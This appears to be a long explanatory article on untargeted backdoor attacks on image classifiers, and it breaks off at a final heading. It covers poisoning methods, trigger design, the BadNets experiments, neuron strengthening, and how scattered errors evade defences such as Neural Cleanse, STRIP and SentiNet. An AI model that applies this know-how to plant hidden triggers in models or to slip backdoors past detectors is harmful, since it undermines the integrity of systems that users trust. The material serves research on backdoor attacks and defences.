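# Stealthiness, effectiveness and dispersibility as goals of untargeted backdoor attacks on image classifiers

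## Image classifiers, backdoors and the three goals

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained classifier that appears only when the picture contains a particular mark or alteration, called the trigger. Most backdoors are targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. For example, every picture with a small white square in the corner might be classified as "truck". An untargeted backdoor succeeds when a picture with the trigger is assigned to any wrong class, and its designers usually also want the wrong answers to be spread over many classes. They judge their attacks by three goals, which are stealthiness, effectiveness and dispersibility.

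### From pixels to one class

To a classifier, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network passes them through layers of adjustable weights and ends with one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

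The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is also the one with the largest logit. Suppose a network with only three classes, cat, dog and truck, gives a photograph the logits 3, 1 and 0. The softmax probabilities are then 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the prediction is "cat". Wu and Zhang (2025) point out in *CUBA*, a paper on untargeted backdoors, that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted class. It does change the confidence. For example, doubling the three logits raises the probability of "cat" to 0.98.

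Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on a labelled image. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p_y$ for an image with label $y$. The loss on the photograph is 0.17 if its label is "cat" and 2.17 if its label is "dog". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes training as a loop that takes a small batch of images, computes the average loss, works out how each weight affects it, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many.

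The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_i - 1$ for the labelled class and $p_i$ for every other class. With the label "dog", the three slopes are 0.844 for cat, −0.886 for dog and 0.042 for truck, so a step downhill raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit by nearly as much. Another textbook, *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), makes the same point about probabilities, which share a fixed total, so raising one lowers the rest. Nothing in the procedure checks whether "dog" was the right label, and a backdoor attack on the training data exploits this.

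### How a backdoor gets in

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits BadNets, published by Gu and colleagues in 2017, as the first attack of this kind. The attacker stamps a trigger on some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class and mixes them back in with the rest. If the trigger is a white square and the target class is "truck", the network must fit cats labelled "cat" and cats with the square labelled "truck". Only the square separates the two groups, so the weight updates make the network associate the square with "truck".

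The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker alters. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on 2,500 (5%) of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The trained model then assigned 97.4% of test images with this trigger to the single target class. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that get the output the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly.

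Lower poisoning rates make an attack harder to spot but often less effective. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) examined models from a public collection at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. At 1%, some of the attacks succeeded only 40 to 70% of the time.

The white square is the crudest kind of trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also lists faint patterns blended over the whole picture, changes to the picture's frequency content, slight geometric warps, and ordinary objects such as glasses. It separately distinguishes attacks by what happens to the labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, so a person inspecting them won't find mislabeled images.

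What an attacker can do depends on what the victim gets from third parties. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes cases where the victim downloads a dataset, uses an outside platform for training, or downloads a finished model. In the first case, the attacker can alter images and perhaps labels, but cannot change the network or its loss function. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) calls this a poison-only attack. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs the training and can build the backdoor objective into the loss function. Wu and Zhang assume this much stronger position, arguing that small firms often lack the data and hardware to train their own models and so download other people's. Other attacks skip training and edit a model's weights or structure. An attack that needs only the dataset also works for an attacker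 with more control, but the reverse does not hold, so comparing the success rates of poison-only and training-controlled attacks is unfair.

### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model trained without tampering misclassifies it. The attacker does not change the model, but computes the alteration for that one image from the model's gradients or from repeated queries. A backdoor attacker does the work before or during training and afterwards only has to apply the trigger. The term "untargeted" is long established in work on adversarial examples, and NIST uses it for those that the model may assign to any incorrect class.

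Universal perturbations come closer. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that one fixed, nearly invisible pattern can change a network's prediction on most images. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such patterns changed the prediction on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) later reached an average of 95.92% over five ImageNet networks in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, computing each pattern on the network it was meant to fool.

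A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a classifier mislabel nearly every image, so its effect looks just like that of an untargeted backdoor. It exploits a flaw that already exists in an untampered model, and the attacker has to search for a pattern that fits that flaw. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger and trains the model to respond to it.

The wrong labels may also be distributed differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mapped each ImageNet class to the class that one network, GoogLeNet, most often mistook it for, and found that the errors converged on a few "dominant labels". These labels emerged from the search without being chosen in advance. Wu and Zhang's comparison table describes the scope of universal perturbations as "uncontrolled random" and their success rate as moderate. "Uncontrolled" is fair, but the errors Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues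 mapped were far from evenly spread, and a success rate of 95.92% is well above moderate.

Some poisoning attacks aim to make a model perform badly on all inputs. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. The guide *Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls it "untargeted poisoning", which is confusing because an untargeted backdoor is meant to preserve accuracy on clean images. Other poisoning attacks use no trigger and make a model fail on a few unaltered test images that the attacker chose beforehand. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data, because the attacker has to add the trigger to both.

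### The three goals

Li, Bai and colleagues stated the three goals together in 2022 for a defensive purpose. They wanted a hidden mark that would let the owner of a dataset tell that someone had trained a model on the data. Attackers have since adopted the same goals.

Effectiveness means that the model misclassifies triggered images. Wu and Zhang's definition also requires the model to classify clean images correctly.

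Stealthiness means that nobody notices the attack. Li, Bai and colleagues mean that the dataset's users should not notice it, while Wu and Zhang mostly mean that the trigger should be as close to invisible as possible.

Dispersibility means that predictions on triggered images spread over many classes. Wu and Zhang regard it as the only goal specific to untargeted backdoors.

### The same trigger, three backdoors

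CIFAR-10 illustrates the contrast. Its classes, numbered 0 to 9, are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its test set has 1,000 images of each. In this example, all 10,000 test images carry the same white square, and the backdoor works perfectly.

A single-target backdoor aimed at class 0 makes the model classify every triggered image as an airplane. An all-to-all backdoor assigns each true class its own wrong class, commonly the next one in the list, $(y+1) \bmod 10$. Cats become deer, deer become dogs, and trucks, the last class, become airplanes. An untargeted backdoor with ideal spread distributes the 1,000 cat images evenly across the nine other classes, about 111 in each, and does the same for every other class.

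The usual way to put a number on spread is entropy. If a share $P_i$ of the predictions falls in class $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} P_i \ln P_i$$

where empty classes count as zero. When all the predictions fall in one class, $H = 0$. Split evenly between two classes they give $\ln 2 = 0.693$, and split 90 to 10 they give only 0.325. The maximum for ten classes is $\ln 10 = 2.303$, which requires exactly a tenth of the predictions in each.

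| Backdoor | What becomes of the 1,000 cats | Entropy over the cats | Entropy over all 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-target | all airplane | 0 | 0 |
| All-to-all | all deer | 0 | 2.303 |
| Untargeted, even spread | about 111 in each of nine classes | 2.197 | 2.303 |

Over the whole test set, the all-to-all and untargeted backdoors give the same distribution of predicted labels. They differ only when predictions are counted within each true class, which is how Li, Bai and colleagues measure dispersibility. The 2.197 in the last row is $\ln 9$. To reach 2.303 ($\ln 10$), the model would have to classify a tenth of the triggered cats correctly, and the attack would fail on those images.

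In the last two rows, "all-to-all" means an attack with a fixed rule for changing labels, such as the next-class rule, and "untargeted" means an attack without one. The distinction matters because someone who knows the rule can predict every output from the true class. *BadBone* (2026), a paper on backdoors in shared pre-trained models, uses "untargeted" for both the next-class rule and randomly drawn wrong labels. That is defensible if the only test is effectiveness, since a cat labelled "deer" is wrong either way.

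A backdoor with several target classes is harder to train than one with a single target, because the network has to recognise what the picture shows as well as whether the trigger is there. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or 100 images. The attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target class, 50.7% with five, and 43.8% with the full all-to-all rule. These rates count a triggered image as a success only if the model assigns it to its target class. In an untargeted attack any wrong class counts, including the model's ordinary mistakes, so a high success rate is easier to reach.

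Attacks with several target classes can get past defences that expect only one. Wang and colleagues tested six such defences on models with 5% of their training data poisoned. The defences cut the success rate of attacks with one target class from 97.4% to below 12.1%, but the rate for attacks with several stayed above 70% in half of the settings. One defence assumes that a network learns the backdoor faster than its main task, which is no longer true when the backdoor is as complicated as the task. The experiments used fixed class mappings, so they are only indirect evidence about scattered errors.

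### What "random" means here

A backdoored classifier normally assigns the same triggered image to the same class every time, although papers on untargeted backdoors often say that it misclassifies such images "randomly". Its weights don't change after training, and *Dive into Deep Learning* accordingly treats a classifier under test as fixed. If a triggered photograph of a cat is classified as "ship" once, it will be classified as "ship" again unless somebody deliberately adds noise at prediction time.

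In the random version of the attack in *BadBone*, the attacker randomly draws a wrong label for each poisoned training image from all the classes except the true one. After training, the predicted class varies between images, so the model may classify one cat image with the trigger as "ship" and the next as "frog". Li, Bai and colleagues accordingly define dispersibility over "different images having the same label". The model gives the same photograph the same class every time, so an attacker who can query it can find out in advance which wrong class that photograph will get.

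Predictions can be spread across classes even when the model is confident about each image. It could give the first cat 99% for "ship" and the second 99% for "frog", so that every softmax output is sharply peaked while the predictions as a group are evenly dispersed. A model could also give every triggered cat nearly equal probabilities for all classes, with "ship" always slightly the highest. Each output would then have close to the maximum entropy, but the predicted classes would have an entropy of zero because they would all be "ship".

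## The first untargeted backdoor, tested on traffic signs in 2017

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described both targeted and untargeted attacks and ran an experiment on the untargeted kind. They assumed that a user without enough computing power outsources training by sending a network's design to a trainer, who sends back the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer and so measures the network's accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled images the trainer has never seen. The user rejects the network if its accuracy falls below an acceptance level $a^*$, which might come from a contract, from knowledge of the task, or from a simpler model that the user trained in-house.

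### Two conditions

A malicious trainer returns the weights $\Theta^{adv}$ in place of the weights $\Theta^*$ that honest training would have produced. The first condition is that the network $F$ with these weights still passes the user's test, where $\mathcal{A}$ stands for accuracy:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*$$

The second condition applies to every image $x$ that carries the trigger:

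$$\arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \ne \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

Here $\arg\max$ is the predicted class, and $l(x)$ is the class the backdoored network gives the image. The attacker specifies $l$ exactly in a targeted attack but leaves it open in an untargeted one, which Gu and colleagues count as a success "as long as backdoored inputs are incorrectly classified".

The formula differs slightly from the sentence. It requires the backdoored network's output to differ from an honest network's, whereas the sentence requires the output to be wrong. If the honest network mistakes a stop sign for a warning sign, a backdoored network that correctly classifies it as a stop sign meets only the formula's requirement. The difference is negligible when honest networks are 99.5% accurate, but some networks in *BadNets* misclassified more than a quarter of clean images. The experiments report plain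 accuracy, which matches the sentence's requirement.

Both conditions concern effectiveness, and the first also gives the attack limited stealthiness, since the user's test does not expose it. Neither condition restricts how visible the trigger is or how the values of $l$ are spread over the classes. For example, a network that classified every triggered image as a speed-limit sign would still meet the untargeted goal on every other type of sign.

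### Why a backdoor passes an ordinary test

The user's test can only reveal a backdoor if some of the test images carry the trigger. Suppose a share $q$ of all images carries it by chance, and the user draws $n$ test images independently. The probability that none of them carries it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a fraction $q = 1/10{,}000$ of road signs happen to have a yellow sticker in the right place, a test on 1,000 signs misses the trigger with probability 0.905. For a 95% chance of including at least one such sign, the user needs about $3/q$ images, or 30,000. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally, in which case $q = 0$ and no number of ordinary test images is enough. For their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used bright pixels in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner was dark in all the original images.

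Even a test that includes the trigger may not expose the attack. A network with 90% accuracy makes about 100 mistakes on 1,000 images, and chance moves that number up or down by nine or ten, so one extra mistake caused by a sticker would not stand out. The user would have to look through the misclassified images and notice the sticker.

None of this depends on which wrong answer the trigger produces, so it applies equally to targeted backdoors. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) accordingly includes normal clean accuracy in its description of a typical targeted backdoor. Wu and Zhang call their untargeted attack "naturally stealthy" because it only fires under specific conditions, an advantage that every backdoor has. They also argue that scattered errors are harder to detect statistically than errors in one class, but this only matters once a tester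 has a fair number of triggered images to compare.

The argument weakens when the trigger is a common object. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects and trained face recognition models on the pictures. With sunglasses as the trigger and a quarter of the training images poisoned, one model identified every clean test photograph correctly and assigned every photograph with sunglasses to the attacker's chosen person. But the clean photographs included none of the seven objects. If 2% of the people in a user's validation set wore sunglasses, a set of 1,000 photographs would contain about 20 of them, with roughly a one in 600 million chance of containing none. It would be hard to overlook 20 different people identified as the same person. An untargeted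 backdoor would give them various wrong names, which is less striking, but accuracy would fall just as much.

The argument also applies only to tests of accuracy. Someone who looks through a poisoned dataset may find signs with yellow squares and wrong labels, although in outsourced training only the trainer has the altered copies. The user does receive the weights, and Gu and colleagues suggested looking for parts of the network that stay inactive throughout validation. Later defences also use more than validation accuracy.

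### Random wrong labels on road signs

For the main experiment, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, which they sorted into three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their network, Faster R-CNN, first locates the signs in a picture taken from a car and then classifies each one. The three triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The researchers added the triggers digitally, scaling them to the size of the sign but not adjusting them for its angle.

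For each trigger they trained two networks. One was targeted and turned stop signs into speed-limit signs. For the other, which they called the random target attack, they gave each poisoned training image a label drawn at random from the two wrong classes. They published the random-target results for the yellow square only:

| Accuracy (%) | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
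| Honest network, clean signs | 87.8 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Honest network, signs with sticker | 81.3 | 72.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
| Backdoored network, clean signs | 87.8 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| Backdoored network, signs with sticker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The second row is a control. The yellow square alone lowered the honest network's accuracy by 8 points, and by almost 16 on speed-limit signs, because it hides part of the sign. The backdoor therefore accounts for the rest of the fall, from 82.0% to 1.3%. Any misclassification counts as success for an untargeted attack, so this one succeeded on 98.7% of triggered signs.

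Clean accuracy is less impressive. Gu and colleagues call 86.4% "only marginally lower" than 90.0%, but a user with an acceptance level of 88% would have rejected this network. The targeted network with the same yellow square reached 89.3%, but a gap of three points could easily come from chance differences in training. There was only one network for each combination of trigger and attack, and the three targeted networks alone ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, so the gap is weak evidence that random labels reduce clean accuracy more than a fixed target does.

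The experiment provides almost no evidence about dispersibility. Each sign had only two wrong classes, so the entropy within a true class could not exceed $\ln 2 = 0.693$ as long as the attack succeeded. The paper also did not report how the errors divided between the two. A network that classified every triggered stop sign as a warning sign would have the same accuracy as one that split them evenly between the wrong classes. The labels in the training data were random, but the network's predictions may still have favored one class.

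The result is also limited because the untargeted backdoor was not tested on a real sign with a physical trigger. The well-known photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note, which the network labelled as a speed limit with 95% confidence, was used to test a targeted backdoor. The code page of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also offers the random attack as an option but lists results only for the targeted attack, from a slightly different implementation.

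The word "untargeted" has a different meaning in later papers on object detectors. *BadDet+* (2026) uses it for attacks that make objects of any class disappear from a detector's output, whereas in the 2017 experiment the signs received wrong labels.

### Every digit moved up by one

*BadNets* also includes an attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits in ten classes. In the all-to-all version, Gu and colleagues used the next-class rule, so that a 3 with the trigger became a 4. The backdoored network gave a label other than the attacker's on only 0.56% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the honest network.

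The backdoored network's two error rates are close because it has to recognise the digit with or without the trigger, so a digit that is hard to read is hard either way. The digit 9 had the highest error in both conditions, at 0.99%.

This attack is targeted under the definitions in *BadNets*, because the attacker specifies every output. The result shows that an ordinary network can hold two complete sets of answers in the same weights and switch between them on a single cue, without any addition to its structure. The poisoning was heavy, as the lowest share of triggered images that Gu and colleagues report is 10%. Raising that share made the backdoor more reliable but caused more errors on clean digits.

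### From American to Swedish signs

The untargeted goal fits a second scenario in *BadNets*, transfer learning, particularly well. In transfer learning, a user downloads a trained network and adapts it to a related task, usually by keeping the early layers and retraining the last ones. The new task may have different classes, so the target class an attacker chose for the old task may no longer exist. The attacker can still hope the trigger will cause mistakes of some kind.

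Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US network to classify Swedish signs into five categories, as a user might. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on Swedish signs without the trigger. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% of a network derived from a US model without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger sticker, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

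The backdoor had survived, but in a weak form. It made a difference of 8.6 points on triggered signs, compared with more than 80 in the US network. Most triggered Swedish signs were still classified correctly.

To strengthen it, they multiplied the input weights of three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network by a factor $k$ before handing the network to the user. They had found that these neurons appeared to respond only to the trigger.

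| Swedish network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with sticker (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored, $k=1$ | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| $k=10$ | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| $k=20$ | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| $k=50$ | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| $k=100$ | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Gu and colleagues single out $k=20$ as a good trade-off, with accuracy dropping 3% on clean images and more than 25% on triggered ones. Their results support the second figure but not the first, since clean accuracy at $k=20$ is 4.4 points below that of the honest network and 6.6 below that of the backdoored network without strengthening. Beyond $k=50$ the trade-off is no longer good, because clean and triggered accuracy fall by almost the same amount. A user who required the honest network's 72.7% clean accuracy would have accepted only the backdoored network without strengthening.

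The loss of clean accuracy also casts doubt on the idea that these neurons fire "if and only if" the trigger is present. A neuron in this layer outputs $\max(0, s)$, where $s$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias. Gu, Liu and colleagues multiplied both the weights and the biases by $k$, according to the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, so the output became $k \cdot \max(0, s)$. If the neurons had output zero for all clean signs, this change could not have affected how the network handled those signs. Clean accuracy fell by 15.5 points between $k=1$ and $k=100$, so some of the neurons probably respond to clean Swedish signs too. The original evidence was a plot of average activations, which can hide a weak or occasional response.

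Getting a tampered network to a user looked easy at the time. In the 2019 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular repository, and found that 20 of 27 model pages listed no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a download. The Keras library listed checksums, but a bug kept it from checking them. When Gu and colleagues replaced a checksum with zeros, the model still loaded.

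### Who was first

Several later papers present untargeted backdoors as new. In 2022, Li and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, all existing backdoor attacks were targeted. They cited *BadNets*, but described only its version with a fixed target label. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) stated in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks With Imperceptible Trigger* that existing attacks "can only cause targeted misclassification". They defined their own attack as making the model assign random incorrect labels to triggered images, which is very close to the goal of the random target attack seven years earlier.

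Wu and Zhang went further in 2025, writing that backdoors had been "inherently targeted" ever since *BadNets*. This overlooks the 2017 experiment, the 2022 paper and the 2024 paper, which Yinghao Wu co-authored. For their own attack, they claim only that it is the first untargeted backdoor "with controllability", meaning that the attacker can restrict the wrong answers to a chosen set of classes, and nothing in *BadNets* contradicts that.

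*BadNets* defined an untargeted attack by its errors alone, and the yellow square was a working example under that definition. One could still defend the later papers by arguing that an untargeted backdoor must scatter its errors across classes, which nobody had shown in 2017. Spread became a separate goal only in the 2022 paper, which included a formula to measure it.

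## How stealth came to mean more than passing a test, 2018 to 2022

In the 2017 threat model, a backdoor was hidden if the network passed the user's accuracy test. Over the next five years, researchers developed ways to inspect the training images, their labels, the network's internals and its predictions. An attack can escape one kind of inspection but not another, so "stealthy" now has several meanings, and scattering the wrong answers helps with only some of them.

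### What there is to hide

The most literal meaning is a trigger that people cannot see. Researchers usually measure this as a distance between an image and its triggered copy. The $L_0$ distance is the number of pixel values that differ, $L_\infty$ is the largest single difference, and $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, make such a limit part of their definition of a trigger. Many papers also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for fainter triggers:

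$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images' pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. Two other common measures are designed to match human vision more closely. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures how much the features that a trained network extracts from the two images differ, so a lower value is better for the attacker.

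These measures can disagree. The table compares two triggers on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels:

| Trigger | $L_0$ | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 square, black turned white | 27 | 255 | 1,325 | 20.6 dB |
| Every value shifted by 10 | 3,072 | 10 | 554 | 28.1 dB |

The square scores better on $L_0$ but worse on the other three measures. A slight warp of the image can be hard to notice and still score badly on all four, because it moves edges by a pixel. Whether a person would notice the change may also not matter, since many classifiers run without anyone looking at the pictures, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP*.

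Wrong labels can also reveal an attack. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 poisoned images. They found more than 20 of the poisoned images, plainly mislabelled, among the 300 whose labels the classifier gave the lowest probability. This filter does not use a target class, so it should catch randomly mislabelled images just as well.

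Keeping the correct labels avoids the problem but weakens the attack. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on correctly labelled images of the target class, the network could classify those images by their ordinary features and learned little about the trigger. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The attack worked much better when they first distorted the poisoned images to make the ordinary features harder to learn from. Larger distortions made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible.

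An attack can also leave traces in the network's weights, in its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), or as a pattern in its predictions. The best-known early defences look for traces in the activations or predictions.

### Neural Cleanse and the shortcut to one class

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start with a finished network and some clean images. For each class $t$, they search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images of all the other classes to $t$. The patch consists of a pattern and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The search minimises

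$$\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda |m|$$

over the clean images, where $x'$ is an image with the patch, $f(x')$ is the network's output, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's entries. The researchers adjust $\lambda$ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

In a clean network, every class needs a fairly large patch. If a backdoor leads to "truck", the attacker's small square is enough for that class, so its patch is unusually small. Wang, Yao and colleagues take the median patch size and the median distance from it, then multiply this distance by 1.4826 to get a unit comparable to a standard deviation. They count a class as infected if its patch size is more than two units below the median. If the ten sizes are 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85, the median is 71 and the unit is 10.4, so the smallest patch is 5.7 units below the median.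 In their experiments, all six infected networks scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2.

The trace is therefore a small patch that makes the network assign nearly every image to the same class. If an untargeted backdoor spreads its errors evenly over ten classes, the attacker's square makes the network label only about one in nine images from the other classes "truck", far short of 99%. The search must find some other patch, which will probably be about as large as the one it would find in a clean network. The same is true of every class, so there should be no outlier, although the search might still find a variant of the trigger that favours one class.

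An untargeted backdoor differs from one with many targets because it scatters errors without giving any class its own trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues inserted a separate trigger for each target into a traffic-sign network with 43 classes. The outlier test became unreliable once more than eight classes were infected, but the search still recovered the right trigger for each infected class, and a person could have spotted the triggers among the patches.

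*DeBackdoor* (2025) can also detect an all-to-all backdoor, because it runs a similar search on images of one true class at a time. Under the next-class rule, all triggered cats become deer, so a single patch works on all of them. The method detected all-to-all versions of two attacks perfectly. If the cats scatter over nine classes instead, this search has the same one-in-nine problem.

Searching for the smallest patch that causes any kind of error should find an untargeted trigger, but it gives only one patch size per network, with no other classes for comparison. Universal perturbations fool clean networks too, so a defender would need comparable clean networks to know what size is suspicious.

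### STRIP and SentiNet, which test one image at a time

STRIP checks each incoming image while the network is in use. Gao and colleagues blend the image with 100 clean ones, one at a time, and run all the blends through the network. A cat blended with a ship or a frog gets varied and often uncertain predictions. A cat with a strong trigger keeps going to the target class. The score is the average entropy of the network's outputs:

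$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of blends and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$. STRIP treats an image as triggered if it scores below a threshold. For one CIFAR-10 network, a threshold of 0.28 gave false alarms on 1% of clean images, and STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered ones. When the trigger was 90% transparent and almost invisible to people, STRIP still missed only 0.1% of triggered images.

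Gao and colleagues describe this score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures uncertainty within each prediction, which can be low even when the predicted classes are scattered. If the network assigns the 100 blends of a triggered image to nine different classes, with 99% confidence for each blend and the remaining 1% split evenly among the other classes, $H$ is 0.11 and STRIP flags the image. If the network instead gives each of nine wrong classes a probability of 1/9 for every blend, $H$ is 3.17 and the image passes.

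Training on random wrong labels pushes a network towards uncertain predictions. If the wrong label for a triggered image is unpredictable, the network minimises expected cross-entropy by giving every wrong class the same probability. A network that memorises individual training images may make more confident predictions. Escaping STRIP therefore depends on uncertain predictions, which dispersibility does not guarantee.

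Using several target classes is not enough to evade STRIP either. Gao and colleagues trained a network with ten triggers for ten target classes, and STRIP caught nearly all the triggered images because each trigger still forced its images into one class. They thought triggers that work only on some true classes might evade STRIP, but left such triggers outside their threat model.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the region that most influences the prediction for a suspicious image and pastes it onto clean images. It also pastes noise in the same shape, to check whether the region causes errors just by covering part of the image. It counts the classifier as fooled only if an image with the region pasted on gets the same class as the suspicious image.

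Suppose the network classified the suspicious image as a ship, and there are 100 clean images, ten from each of ten classes. With a perfect single-target backdoor, the network labels all 100 as ships. With evenly scattered errors, it mislabels the ten real ships and labels a ninth of the other 90 as ships, for a count of ten. A harmless region that changes no predictions also gives a count of ten, because the network already labeled the ten real ships correctly.

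SentiNet depends on a single target because of one line in its algorithm. If that line counted every wrong answer, the trigger would score 100 and the harmless region zero. Chou and colleagues describe roughly this version of the test in their introduction. With either count, SentiNet works only if the trigger is confined to a small area, so it is unsuited to faint patterns that cover the whole picture.

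### Tests that work label by label

Two methods from 2018 examine the training data, so they cannot help someone who receives only a finished model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations of its last hidden layer, and uses them to divide the images under each label into two clusters. The network predicts "6" for both a genuine 6 and a triggered 5 labelled "6", but for different reasons, so their activations tend to differ.

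In their main test on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues labelled each triggered image as the next class, so every class was a target. With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, which shows that the method does not need a single target class. Random wrong labels would also mix several true classes under each label, but that need not defeat the method. When triggered images of 4, 5 and 6 were all relabelled as one other class, accuracy was still 99.9%.

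The defender must then decide which cluster, if any, is poisoned. Chen and colleagues retrain the network without a suspect cluster and use it to classify that cluster's images. They compare $l$, the number of images that get their given label, with $p$, the number that go to the most common other class, and treat the cluster as poisoned if $l/p$ is below 1. If all the poisoned images come from one class, the cluster passes as clean only when more than half of them get their given label. If they come evenly from nine classes, $p$ is much smaller and a little over a tenth is enough. In the experiments, at most 5% of the images in a poisoned cluster got their given label, which is below both thresholds but closer to the second.

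Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also compare activations within each label. They find the direction in which the activations vary most, score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, remove the highest scorers and retrain. They prove that this separates the two groups reliably if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

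where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average activations of the clean and poisoned images, $\sigma^2$ limits the variance in each group, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the images with that label.

Spreading the poisoned images across labels helps the attacker somewhat here. Suppose 500 are added to CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. If they all get the same label, $\varepsilon$ is 9.1% and the averages must be at least $8.1\sigma$ apart to meet the condition. With 50 under each of the ten labels, $\varepsilon$ falls to 1% and the required gap rises to $24.6\sigma$. The condition is sufficient for detection but not necessary, so an attack that doesn't meet it may still be caught.

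Single-target attacks can also escape this test. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied it to 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the threshold set to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, apparently because their activations overlapped with those of clean images.

Wu and Zhang argue that defences generally assume an attack consistently causes errors towards a preset class, and that this assumption fails for untargeted attacks. The claim holds for Neural Cleanse, and for SentiNet as its algorithm is written, but not for activation clustering, which had succeeded on an all-to-all attack seven years earlier. The label filter of Turner and colleagues does not need a target class either.

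### What a day's predictions reveal

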